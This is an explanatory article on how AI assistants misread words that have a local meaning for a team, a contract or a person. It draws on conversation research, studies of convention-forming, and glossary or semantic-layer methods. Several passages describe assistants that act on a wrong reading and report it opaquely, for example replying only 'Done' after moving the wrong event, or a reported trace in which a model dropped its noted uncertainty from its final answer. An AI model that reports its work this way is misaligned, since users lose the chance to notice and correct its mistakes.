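# Detecting when a user's word means something other than the model assumes

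## When a familiar word has a local meaning

People often give familiar words meanings that only their own group uses. A team might name a project after a city, or a contract might limit an everyday noun to a list in an appendix. Colleagues and parties to the contract easily understand the word as intended, but an AI assistant may not. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned to continue and answer text from a very large body of writing, and it tends to use the meaning most common in that writing. A word's *default sense* is the meaning a model gives it when the context doesn't indicate another. Its *local sense* is the meaning or scope it has for one user, team, document or community.

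Suppose a user types "Move Phoenix to next week" to an assistant that can edit their calendar. Phoenix is a project, and the user wants to postpone its review meeting, which the calendar lists only as "Thursday review". The calendar also holds a trip to Phoenix, Arizona. The assistant takes "Phoenix" to mean the city, moves the trip, and replies that the change is done, so the user sees no sign of a mistake. They may not find out until the meeting goes ahead on Thursday or they arrive at the airport for the trip.

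### Unknown words, ambiguous words and familiar ones

Sometimes a word is simply unknown to the model, which then has no reading to offer. Sometimes it is visibly ambiguous: several readings are in view and nothing decides between them. One workplace email shows both. Raghavan, Nychis and Murty (2026), in *X-SYNTH*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, a log of a salesperson's activity that included an email headed "Create FZ for PO". The model's reasoning marked FZ as unknown and wondered whether PO stood for purchase order, project owner or something specific to the team. In that office FZ meant "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a new business opportunity record, and PO did mean purchase order. Noticing the gap did not rescue the task, since the model went on to report that there was no opportunity to file. Still, the trouble was written down where somebody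 could act on it. (All three researchers work for a company that builds software to fill such gaps, and they picked this trace as an illustration. It gives no idea how often models notice.)

Phoenix is different because the word is familiar and its local sense is unstated. One reading comes to mind easily, fits the sentence, and matches a trip on the calendar. If the calendar had also listed a "Phoenix review", the request would have been visibly ambiguous and the assistant would have had a reason to ask. The difficulty therefore depends on the word, on who is reading it, and on what else that reader can see.

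*Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994), a paper on dialogue systems, distinguishes *not understanding* from *misunderstanding*. In not understanding, a participant fails to find one complete interpretation of an utterance, either because there is none or because there are several and no way to choose, and is aware of this. FZ and PO are examples. In misunderstanding, as with Phoenix, the participant reaches an interpretation and believes it is correct, but the speaker intended a different one, and the participant is at first unaware that anything has gone wrong.

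A misunderstanding therefore looks like success to the person or system that makes it. *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference* (McRoy and Hirst, 1995) describes how people check what they hear against their expectations and presume that they have understood if nothing unusual turns up. A request to postpone a trip is not unusual, so it passes this check. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* (Danieli, 1997), a study of a spoken railway information service, describes non-understanding as less troublesome than misunderstanding because the system usually detected it at once and could ask the caller for the stations again.

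That leaves the user to catch the mistake. The user knows what Phoenix means but cannot tell how the assistant has understood it until the assistant responds. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), following the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff, describes how one party speaks, the other responds in a way that shows some understanding, and the first then has a chance to correct any misunderstanding the response has revealed, which is called *repair*. How good that chance is depends on the wording of the response. The user can see the misreading in "Your Phoenix trip now starts on the 14th" but not in "Done".

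### Misunderstanding as a process

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) places this kind of failure in a wider scheme drawn from nine fields, ranging from communication engineering to social psychology. It defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between the meaning a speaker intended and the meaning a listener reconstructed. Ambiguity alone does not qualify, because it is a property of the message and the listener may still pick the intended reading. Disagreement does not qualify either, because the listener understands the speaker and then objects. The divergence must also be material, meaning that it leads the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. If the project's review took place in Phoenix and moving the trip also moved the review, the assistant's misreading would do no harm and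 would not count.

The taxonomy lists eleven mechanisms at eight points in an exchange. Eight of the mechanisms mainly generate a divergence, two mainly amplify an existing one, and the last, repair failure, determines whether anyone catches it. In the invented request, the primary mechanism is fairly clearly referential misalignment, in which two parties connect one expression to different things. Abbaschian's example is a mother who tells her daughter to "switch that off", meaning the television, while the daughter thinks she means the oven alarm. The user has also overestimated the common ground by assuming that the assistant knows about the project, and a bare "Done" adds repair failure. The mother corrected her daughter in the next turn, but the calendar error stays in the state that Abbaschian calls undetected, rather than detected but unresolved, or detected and resolved.

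A little probability shows why the listener's confidence is no protection. Abbaschian models interpretation as Bayesian inference, in which a listener weighs each candidate meaning *m* in the light of the message *Y* and background knowledge *K*:

p(m | Y, K) ∝ p(Y | m, K) × p(m | K)

The first factor on the right is how well the message fits the meaning, and the second is how likely the meaning was before the message arrived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Move Phoenix to next week" fits a trip and a project equally well, and that beforehand the city is 49 times as likely as any project of that name. The fit cancels out, and the assistant is 98% sure the user means the city. This inference is sound given what the assistant knows, but it is wrong because the user means the project. Abbaschian notes more generally that a listener may be unsure and still act on the intended meaning,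 or may be very confident in an unintended one. The model therefore uses separate thresholds for whether a material misunderstanding exists and whether the conversation has produced enough evidence to reveal it.

The scheme is useful mainly as a vocabulary. Abbaschian has not fitted the model to data, so it doesn't show how common each mechanism is. He coded all nine example dialogues alone and took only three of them from documented material. Any work on this subject also relies on biased evidence, since researchers usually learn of a misunderstanding when somebody corrects it. People may be less likely to correct machines. Abbaschian cites a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, in which participants tried to repair misunderstandings less often when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words they were hearing.

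### Where local senses come from

Local senses are a normal part of language. *Using Language* (Clark, 1996) argues that a word has a conventional meaning only within some community, so each person knows many *communal lexicons*. Some entries, such as "pion" in physics, belong to only one lexicon and are easy to recognize as jargon. Most word forms belong to several lexicons, with different meanings. For example, most people use "fruit" to mean something sweet to eat, while botanists use it to mean the ripened ovary of a seed plant, edible or not.

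Workplaces are communities in Clark's sense, and they coin project names like Phoenix and give general business terms narrower meanings. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) gives the example of "qualified opportunity", a common sales phrase that each firm defines for itself. The paper claims that the difference between the firm's definition and the general one is the whole operational content of the concept. It offers this claim in support of a proposed system and does not measure it, but the claim is plausible for a salesperson whose bonus depends on the number of qualified opportunities. Technical fields have long written glossaries to deal with this problem. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) points to the glossaries in software requirements documents and reports that models are unreliable on the field's standard terms as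 well as on those of a particular project.

Contracts define local meanings deliberately and in writing. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. A later clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, and nothing in that clause shows that the word is narrower than usual. Online communities also keep glossaries, though less formal ones. In many games, a "tank" is a player who takes hits to protect the group. Slang can also use familiar words on purpose. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, distinguishes ordinary phrases that members use as coded references from abbreviations and unknown words.

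Personal shorthand, such as one user's "the deck" or "the usual people", is the hardest source of local meaning to document. It appears in no glossary, and the user may never have explained it to anyone, so past use may be the only evidence. Raghavan and colleagues built a system that used 47 earlier interactions by the same salesperson to interpret "FZ".

### Meaning, referent and scope

A word's local sense can differ from its default in meaning, referent or scope. "Tank" differs in *meaning*, since in a game it stands for another concept. "Phoenix" differs in *referent*, the particular thing a name or description picks out. Philosophers have distinguished sense from reference since Gottlob Frege's work of 1892, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) starts its account of linguistic meaning there. "Trademarks" differs in *scope*.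 The general concept still applies in the contract, but the reader doesn't know how the exhibit limits it.

People can take the same expression to refer to different things without noticing, even when they share a language and a task. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) studied recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route and each has a slightly different map. They labelled separately what the speaker meant by each expression and what the listener took it to mean. Misunderstandings made up 1.8% of expressions overall but 12% under one kind of difference between the maps. According to Abbaschian's summary, the two interpretations diverged markedly where the maps showed different numbers of the same landmark, so that a description that fit only one place on one map could fit two on the other. The exact rates are tentative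 because the labelling relied partly on a language model, but they suggest that such errors are rare overall and concentrated where the two parties have different things in front of them, as the user and the assistant do in the Phoenix case.

The remedy depends on how the local meaning differs from the usual one. Wu and Xiao distinguish a conflict of meaning, where the usual sense supports a different answer and the reader needs the definition, from unspecified scope, where the reader needs only the missing boundary. They add that the fact needed to answer may lie outside the definition. For example, an assistant can know that Phoenix is a project without knowing which meeting belongs to it.

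### What a language model has to go on

As a model learns to predict text in training, it picks up associations between words and the contexts they occur in, and these give each word its default senses. Phoenix occurs in public text mostly as a city or a mythical bird. One team's internal messages, where the word may mean something else, are unlikely to be in the training data. Developers can train a model further on a company's documents, but most assistants encounter a local sense, if at all, in the text they read while answering.

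That text occupies the *context window*, the limited amount a model can process at one time. The window also holds the user's request, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and any documents or tool results that the software adds. If it includes the fact that Phoenix is the billing project, the model can use that fact. Pasting in everything is impractical. Raghavan and colleagues logged 120,000 to 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of on-screen activity per salesperson per day.

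Developers therefore use *retrieval*, in which a search program picks a few passages that resemble the request and places them in the context window. This works poorly for finding a definition when nothing in the request shows that one is needed. A search for "Phoenix" and "next week" may well return hotel bookings instead of the definition of "Phoenix". With commercial contracts, Wu and Xiao found the relevant definition in only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages their retrieval systems returned.

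Some products have *memory*, which consists of notes or records from earlier sessions that the software can put back into the context window. Without it, a user who explains a word on Monday has to explain it again in a new conversation on Tuesday. Memory helps only if somebody has explained the word or the software has inferred its meaning, and if the software retrieves the right note when it is needed.

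In the psychology of language, the assistant is said to lack *common ground*, the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know they share. The entry on the subject in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* distinguishes communal common ground, which people take for granted because they belong to the same profession or city, from personal common ground, which comes from experiences they have had together. People can be wrong about both. Clark imagines discussing a shell on the beach with his son, each assuming they agree on what kind it is, until he mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail shell?" The encyclopedia entry holds that chatbots have little personal common ground with anyone because they have no biography, and that the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with people is that of English speakers. The second claim seems too strong as a description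 of what current models know, since they easily handle the vocabulary of physics or medicine. But they often lack evidence of which community's vocabulary a user is drawing on, and if the word is one team's project name, they don't know the vocabulary either.

### Three views and four questions

One view is that the user and the assistant should work out a word's local meaning in conversation, through acknowledgements, questions and corrections. This view draws on Clark's theory of *grounding*, the work speakers do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Another is that someone should supply the missing definition from the document or team that gave the word its local sense. A third is that the assistant should infer the likely meaning from the evidence it has, and ask only when the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the interruption.

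These views differ in emphasis, and many authors combine them. Wu and Xiao, for example, explain the problem through common ground and then recommend source definitions as the remedy. But the views lead to different predictions on four questions that experiments can address.

Does a model give any sign that it has misread a word? An assistant that asks only when it is worthwhile needs such a sign, and without one the case for supplying definitions in advance is stronger. Does a model keep to a local meaning once it is told? Supplying a definition achieves little if the model returns to the default sense a few paragraphs later. Can questions expose a difference that neither side has noticed? The conversational view depends on this, because a user who believes that "Phoenix" is clear will not explain it. Do assistants ask when they should, and does asking help? An assistant that asked about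 every name in a calendar would avoid the Phoenix error, but few people would keep using it.

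## The view that shared meaning is worked out in conversation

The conversational view starts from the question of how a speaker and a listener find out whether the listener has understood. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, objected that a common account of telling somebody something leaves this out. On that account, the speaker picks the right words, the listener decodes them, and the content becomes something both of them know. In their example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. They would then hold different beliefs about what they had agreed, and whatever they said next would add to the misunderstanding.

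Neither Ann nor Bob can resolve the misunderstanding alone, because Ann doesn't know how Bob understood her words and Bob doesn't know there was another way to take them. The same is true of the user and the assistant in the Phoenix case. The main argument for conversation is that the information that would expose the error is split between the two parties, so they have to bring it together.

Clark and Gregory Murphy argued in a 1982 paper on audience design that speakers fit their words to what they believe a particular listener knows, and that listeners count on this. With a stranger, that belief is based largely on communal common ground, such as a shared profession. People have more to establish when they don't know which communities they share. An assistant and a new user are in much the same position as people on online discussion forums. Myrendal (2015) points out in *Word Meaning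 Negotiation in Online Discussion Forum Communication* that people on these forums have mostly never met, share little common ground at first, and have to work out whether they use words in similar ways.

### Presentation, evidence and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the *presentation phase*, the speaker offers an utterance for the listener to consider. In the *acceptance phase*, the listener gives some evidence of having understood, and the speaker registers it. The contribution is complete when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Schaefer call this standard the *grounding criterion*, and any move that helps meet it is a *grounding act*.

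In a recorded conversation between two British speakers, one asks how much Norman "gets off". The other says "pardon", hears the question again, and replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday". The listener reported trouble by saying "pardon" and claimed to understand by saying "oh". The rest of the reply showed that they had taken the question to be about days off. Clark and Schaefer note that the answer "about six hundred pounds a month" would have revealed a misunderstanding, and that the two would have needed several turns to clear it up.

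Clark and Schaefer describe five main types of evidence of understanding, ranked roughly from weakest to strongest. A listener can keep paying attention, go on to a relevant next turn, acknowledge the utterance ("uh huh"), demonstrate understanding (for example, by paraphrasing), or repeat the words verbatim. Clark and Brennan (1991) explain in *Grounding in Communication* that people look for positive signs of understanding as well as signs of trouble, because speakers who watched only for trouble would often accept things with little justification. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan imagines Don, who has emailed Michael about meeting at a restaurant and may telephone him if no answer comes.

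In principle the checking could go on forever, because an "uh huh" is itself an utterance that the speaker has to hear and accept. Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect weaker evidence at each step. For example, one person gives a book number, the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says thanks. The checking rarely takes more than two or three cycles.

The amount of evidence people need that they have understood each other depends on what they are doing. A caller and a directory enquiries operator insist on exact names and numbers, but friends gossiping do not. By the same reasoning, an assistant should confirm what the user means by "Phoenix" before changing a flight, but perhaps not before drafting a note the user will read anyway.

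Clark and Brennan's *principle of least collaborative effort* holds that people in conversation try to minimise their combined work, from the first utterance to its acceptance. Offering a rough phrase and mending it if necessary often takes less effort than finding a better one at the outset. Sometimes a speaker has no choice, because they don't know enough about the listener to find a better phrase. A user who types "Phoenix" without explanation is being efficient by this standard, since a colleague would have understood it.

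### Agreeing on what to call things

The best-known experiment behind the theory is a matching game. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put a shuffled set into that order by talking to the director. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

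One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms sticking out in front, and by the sixth round said only "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The share of placements that consisted of a single description the matcher accepted straight away rose from 18% at first to 84% in the last round. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and on 3% in the last.

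Shorter descriptions don't by themselves show that the pairs had agreed on anything. As a round goes on, fewer figures remain to be confused with one another, so any sensible speaker would say less towards the end. If that were the only reason, descriptions should have shortened as much within the sixth round as within the first. Instead, the drop within a round shrank from 4.6 words per position in the first to 0.4 in the sixth, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs expected if pairs were relying on descriptions they had already accepted. Some of this shrinkage was bound to happen, because few words were left to cut by then. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which speakers tended to shorten their descriptions only if the listener could talk back, a result that practice alone doesn't easily explain.

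Brennan and Clark asked in 1996 whether people keep using such names after the situation that prompted them has changed. *Common ground*, an online introduction from the University of Edinburgh, describes the study as a card-sorting game in which partners took turns as director. People who had called a picture "the shoe" switched to a narrower name, such as "penny loafer", when other kinds of shoe appeared. Once partners had settled on the narrower name, they often kept it even when a general one would have been enough. Brennan and Clark called these temporary agreements *conceptual pacts*. Brennan (1996) explains in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* that partners reach a shared way of conceiving of a thing and mark it by using the same terms.

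The evidence that pacts persist is weaker than the evidence that descriptions shorten. People often give more detail than a listener needs, so a speaker might keep saying "penny loafer" with no pact in mind. Researchers also dispute how much pacts depend on a particular partner.

A project name like Phoenix resembles a pact that a whole team has kept. On the conversational view, this is a reason to doubt that giving an assistant the team's old messages is enough. The theory implies that speakers stop explaining once their partner has understood, whether or not anyone else has, so an overhearer may catch every word and still not know what a short name refers to. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list Schober and Clark's comparison of partners and overhearers among the studies that confirmed the theory's predictions. An assistant with a team's chat history in its context window is an overhearer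 in this sense, though unlike a person listening live, it can look back to the first use of the name if the history goes back that far.

### Repair, and the reply as a test

Clark and Schaefer quote another recorded exchange in which two speakers understand a familiar word differently. One asks who "evaluates" a property, and the other answers that the building society's surveyor does. The first then says "no" and explains that the question was about who decides the asking price.

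The listener had no reason to hesitate, because "evaluates" is an ordinary word and a surveyor is a sensible answer. The speaker could tell only from the answer that the listener had chosen a different sense. Schegloff described this kind of correction, which conversation analysts call *third-position repair* because it follows the misread utterance and the reply. Speakers also correct themselves in mid-sentence, and listeners ask "pardon?", but those repairs depend on someone sensing trouble before there is a reply. When a listener confidently reads a local word in its default sense, the first chance to correct the misreading usually comes after the reply.

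An assistant's reply can therefore show the user whether it understood, even if no one intended it to. A bare "Done" shows nothing, as the calendar example showed, but a longer reply can be no better. "I've moved Phoenix to next week" repeats the user's own words, which Clark and Schaefer rank as the strongest evidence of understanding, but here it would reassure the user without revealing what the assistant took "Phoenix" to mean. Repetition shows that the listener has the right word, which is enough for a telephone number but not for a word with a local sense, where the meaning is in doubt. A paraphrase that mentions Arizona is much better evidence because it replaces the doubtful word with the assistant's interpretation of it.

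Even a full reply may not reveal a misunderstanding if both senses of a word lead to answers that look alike. The reply about Norman's days off was easy to check because the other reading called for a sum of money. But if a sales manager asks how many qualified opportunities the team had last quarter, an assistant could count by the firm's definition or the general one, and either would give a plausible number. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that listeners who let a conversation go on signal that they believe they have understood, and that they can be wrong. The user also has to read the reply closely and take the trouble to object. If the assistant acts before it replies, as when it changes a flight, the user sees the evidence too late to prevent the mistake. All this assumes that assistants show or check their understanding, and a later section covers how often they do.

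### When people stop to discuss a word

Sometimes people in a conversation stop discussing the topic and discuss a word instead. Myrendal calls this *word meaning negotiation*, and analysed 60 cases from three Swedish forums. In one case, a blogger had written that her nanny "escaped" during a family trip to the United States. A participant objected that prisoners and dogs escape, but employees quit. Another defended the word because the blogger had vouched for the nanny in connection with her visa.

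In these exchanges, someone typically uses a word that turns out to be a problem (the *trigger*), someone else questions or challenges it (the *indicator*), and the participants then discuss what it means (the *negotiation*). *Not Just Semantics* (Larsson and Myrendal, 2024) gives the example of a person who describes themselves as anti-sexist. Another participant asks what they mean by "sexism", and the first person answers that it means treating people differently because of their gender. The question invites a shift from the topic to the word, but the shift happens only when the first person takes it up. Participants may then offer definitions, give examples, or contrast the word with another.

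Myrendal found that negotiations arise from either *non-understanding* or *disagreement*. In non-understanding, somebody does not sufficiently grasp what a word means, as with the question about "sexism", or a misunderstanding has come to light. In disagreement, people differ over what a word can or should mean. Larsson and Myrendal quote a debate over whether piercing a young child's ears is "child abuse", in which people define the phrase in ways that support their side. Most local senses at work should lead to non-understanding, since nobody is likely to dispute a team's right to call its project Phoenix. Disagreement becomes more likely when something depends on a word's boundary. *What do you mean by negotiation?* (Noble, Viloria and colleagues, 2021) quotes a football fan who offers a bet about Lionel Messi's long-range goals and is told to define "long range" first. A salesperson paid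 for each qualified opportunity has a similar reason to care about what counts as "qualified".

*The NeWMe Corpus* (Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open collection of such exchanges. It draws on telephone calls, the British National Corpus (whose spoken part includes conversations, interviews and lectures) and a Reddit debate forum. The researchers searched for likely phrases, such as "What do you mean by", and for turns that repeat a word from the previous turn as a question. Two annotators then sorted the results. They identified 404 negotiations and another 203 attempts, about a third of the total, that nobody took up. In speech, negotiations arose more often from non-understanding than from disagreement, while the reverse was true in the online debates.

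Open negotiation of a word's meaning seems to be rare. Larsson and Myrendal report preliminary labels for 2,857 search results from the spoken part of the British National Corpus. About 4% were negotiations over non-understanding and 0.2% over disagreement, while nearly 92% had nothing to do with negotiating a word's meaning. These figures can't show how often people misread each other's words, because they count negotiations only over problems that somebody noticed.

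The definition also leaves out problems of reference. Someone who asks "Which Phoenix?" wants to know what a name refers to, and the annotators put such questions in a separate category. The calendar error would not count as a word meaning negotiation even if the user caught it. "Trademarks" and "qualified opportunity" fit the definition better.

### Programs that detect these exchanges

In *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025) trained programs to recognise indicators, mainly to help researchers find more examples with less manual sorting. They tested the programs on 4,410 utterances, of which 98 were genuine indicators. The best program was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that developers often adapt for sorting text. It found 55% of the genuine indicators, and 44% of the utterances it flagged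 were genuine. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.49.

Garí Soler and colleagues also gave three general-purpose chat models a description of the task and a few examples, and these models did far worse. The best scored 0.12, about the same as a baseline that relied on fixed phrases. The three were open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the result is little evidence of what a current assistant could do.

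The best program caught 79% of the indicators of disagreement but only 41% of those of non-understanding, which are closer to the problem an assistant faces. Garí Soler and colleagues suspect that the source of the data explains much of this gap, since nearly all the disagreements came from Reddit, where the programs did better overall. The best program correctly rejected 99% of clearly irrelevant utterances but only 58% of near misses, such as requests to explain a whole statement. Surprisingly, the programs usually did best when they saw a single sentence without the surrounding conversation. Some cases can't be decided without that context. "What does this mean?" is probably a question about a word if it follows "I have osteoarthritis", but not if it follows a remark that a statue has its eyes covered.

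A further test used conversations in which the original phrase search had found nothing. One of the researchers checked 600 utterances, many of them chosen because the programs had flagged them or had classified them with low confidence. Only eight were genuine indicators, and in each of the three sources, at most about 3% of the flagged utterances were genuine.

More data and stronger models may well improve these scores, but they would not remove the main limit here, which is that an indicator exists only after somebody has noticed a problem and spoken up. The user who reads "Done" produces no indicator, and neither do colleagues who leave a meeting wrongly believing that they agree. *Potentially Problematic Word Usages and How to Detect Them* (2025), a survey by the same three researchers, proposes looking for word uses that are likely to cause trouble, which could in principle happen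 before anyone complains. The researchers add that no earlier work has tried to capture the problem in full.

### People and models as partners

Most of the evidence so far comes from people talking to people. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether a person and a model can build up shared names in the same way. They ran an online tangram game with pairs of people, pairs made of two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, and mixed pairs. The partners took turns as director over 50 rounds, split into five blocks that each used all 10 figures once. After every round, both partners saw the director's figure and the matcher's choice. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human, and they kept data from 109 people.

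| Pair | Accuracy in block 1 | Accuracy late in the game | Words per message in block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% (block 5) | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% (block 5) | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% (block 4) | 56 |

Mixed pairs improved at about the same pace as human pairs, but they started and stayed far behind. Pairs of models started equally low, then jumped to 86% in the second block. People mostly named a figure by what it resembled, whereas GPT-5 tended to list shapes and their positions. Resemblance accounted for 68% of descriptions in human pairs and 5% in model pairs. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the model did not adopt.

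A second experiment tested whether this difference in style was the cause. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a "humanlike" prompt, which told it to describe figures by resemblance, keep its messages very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs were then as short as those in human pairs. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt, but human pairs were still clearly more accurate and reused more of each other's words. Of the people who played with the prompted model, 59% thought it was human, a rate no different from guessing, so a partner can apparently sound human without developing a shared vocabulary.

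Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need shared *interpretive biases*, or similar tendencies in how they see a figure and interpret a description of it. This fits the overall pattern, since both people and models could form conventions with their own kind, so neither lacked the basic ability, and a change of style did not close the gap.

The results of the first block do not fit a simple version of this idea well. If two copies of a model interpret descriptions alike, they should have beaten the mixed pairs from the start, yet they scored 56% against 54%. The shared biases would have to help mainly in learning from feedback. Memory might be the explanation instead. A model can refer back to the exact text of every earlier message, so two copies could attach a long description to a figure and repeat it, however either of them interpreted the figure. Few people could do that with a 56-word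 description. But memory does not explain the second experiment well, because the names were short enough for anyone to remember and mixed pairs still lagged. On balance the result favours some difference in interpretation, though the experiments never varied the biases directly, since every model pair consisted of identical copies with identical instructions. A game between two different models would be a better test.

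Two other studies that Jones and colleagues summarise complicate this account. Zeng and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets and kept one partner as director throughout. Their model pairs failed to form conventions and became less accurate as the game went on, so shared biases, if they help, are evidently not enough. Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) found that models did form conventions with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and short messages, although only the model spoke in that study. The barrier to forming conventions between people and models therefore does not seem fixed, and models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

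It is also unclear how much of this applies to words used at work. A tangram has no name until the partners invent one, and the name works only if both can see the likeness. "Phoenix" is already a name, and an assistant only needs to learn and remember what it refers to. Shared biases probably matter more for a user's shorthand, such as "the usual people", where the listener has to judge who belongs. The game was easier than real use in one respect, because players learned after every round whether they had understood each other. Even so, the mixed pairs still got about three in ten figures wrong in the final block.

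## The view that the missing definition should be supplied

Conversation can reveal that Phoenix is a project, but only if the user notices a mistake or the assistant thinks to ask. On the second view, it is better to give the assistant the definition beforehand. The main argument is that a more intelligent model may be better at suspecting that a word has a local sense, but it still can't deduce which sense the team chose. The team could as easily have called its billing project Denver, so general knowledge doesn't imply that Phoenix is the billing project. A firm's rule for counting qualified opportunities is partly arbitrary in the same way.

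*Corporate Language Model (CLM)* starts from the premise that general models have strong expectations about language but effectively none about one firm's terms, incentives and accumulated exceptions. Wu and Xiao provide some evidence for this view. When a model answered questions about an invented vocabulary, the source's own definitions corrected most of its errors, while explanations it wrote from its own knowledge hardly helped.

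People need the missing information too. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) cites BIRD, an earlier benchmark that tests how well models and people turn questions into database queries. Adding one sentence of background knowledge to each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 55% and human experts' accuracy from 72% to 93%. The experts gained about as much as the model did, even though they started out far more accurate.

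### How a definition reaches the model

The simplest method is to put a glossary in the prompt. If the developer's instructions include "Phoenix: the billing project, reviewed on Thursdays", the model can use that entry to pick the right calendar event. A large organisation has too many terms to include them all, so the software has to choose among them. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that label equipment data, would include only the terms that occur in the case at hand. It gives the example of the label DISCH, which may mean the discharge side of a mixing box on one air handler and a position after the coil on another. Because a single expansion would hide this difference, each entry would state the equipment it covers, the passage that authorises it, its version and who is responsible for it.

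Looking up a term in a glossary is easier than searching documents, because the term itself is the search key. *UniDataAgent* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the telecoms company China Unicom that works this way. It matches the words of a question against the names and aliases in a store of business definitions, then adds synonyms and related entries. The result gives the model the measure a word stands for, the database fields that hold it and the way to calculate it. A model drafts the store from database descriptions and company documents, a second program tests the draft on typical business questions, and experts review the doubtful or important changes. Building the store took a few hours, compared with about a week by hand.

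A *semantic layer* is a company's governed list of what its data terms mean. It might specify that "sales" means online sales unless the question names another channel, and that "region" means where the customer lives, not where the store is. Rumiantsau and Fokeev distinguish two forms. In the *context form*, the list is a document that the model reads with the question. In the *runtime form*, the list is code. The model requests a measure by name, and a program turns the request into a database query.

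A request for an undefined measure then produces an error message instead of a plausible number, which makes some misunderstandings visible. This does not help if the model picks the wrong one of two measures the company has defined.

The fourth method is memory, which can record personal shorthand, for example in a note that "the usual people" means Dana, Lee and Omar. But a model usually writes the notes, and it can get them wrong.

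### What a page of definitions adds

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the context form with 100 plain-English questions about a fictional retailer's 25-table sample database. Both work at Cube, a company that makes a semantic layer. Three models each had one attempt at writing a query for every question, with no tools and no chance to correct errors. In one condition, the models were given only the question and the structure of the database. In the other, they were also given a document of about 2,200 tokens, written by an analyst who knew the data. It explained which tables to use, how to calculate common measures, how to read oddly coded fields and how to resolve ambiguous words.

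Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the results matched those of a reference query. The researchers dropped one question because its reference query ran out of memory, which left 99.

| Model | Correct without the document | Correct with the document | Questions right only with it | Questions right only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
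| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains of 17 to 23 percentage points are too large to be due to chance, but the differences between models within each condition could be. On this test, a team would have gained more by writing the document than by switching to another of the three models.

Many of the errors that the document prevented were hard for both the model and the user to spot, because the queries ran normally and returned numbers. Without the document, a model might answer a question about "sales" from the wrong table. Models also added up daily stock counts as if each day's stock were new, which made inventory about a thousand times too large.

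It is less clear how much of the gain came from explaining words. The document mixed definitions with formulas and notes on data formats, and the researchers didn't test these separately. The analyst had not seen the questions "in their final form", so earlier drafts may have influenced what went into the document. One of the tested models also served as the judge, though it graded both conditions. Even so, a paired gain of this size is good evidence that the models lacked information a knowledgeable colleague could have written down in a few pages.

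Duan and colleagues report a similar overall gain on 40 real questions from China Unicom. Their system answered 95% correctly, compared with 72.5% for one that retrieved ordinary business documents. Only two of the nine additional correct answers came from the 22 questions that mainly required finding the right measure, population or period. The other seven came from questions that compared every province or combined several measures. The store of definitions clearly helped with complete and consistent calculation, but there is little evidence that it helped the model interpret individual terms.

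### Recovering a term from past use

A model can use a glossary entry only after someone has written it. Raghavan and colleagues tried to do without one in the "Create FZ for PO" case, where Claude Opus 4.6 marked both abbreviations as unknown and then reported that there was no opportunity to file. Kumar, who sent the email, was in fact asking the seller to file one.

In the test, the model had nobody to ask, and it did not mention the doubt in its answer. Someone who read only the final line would have thought there was nothing to do.

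Raghavan and colleagues' system, X-SYNTH, also had the seller's history. It keeps a profile of each worker's habits and uses it to score how important each record is to that person, based on their behaviour. It multiplies this score by another for how well the record's content fits the request, so a record must score well on both to rank highly. The system inferred what FZ meant from the seller's 47 earlier interactions and what PO meant from exchanges with Kumar, and it recommended filing the opportunity. This is closer to the third view, because the system inferred the definitions from past use and nobody supplied them.

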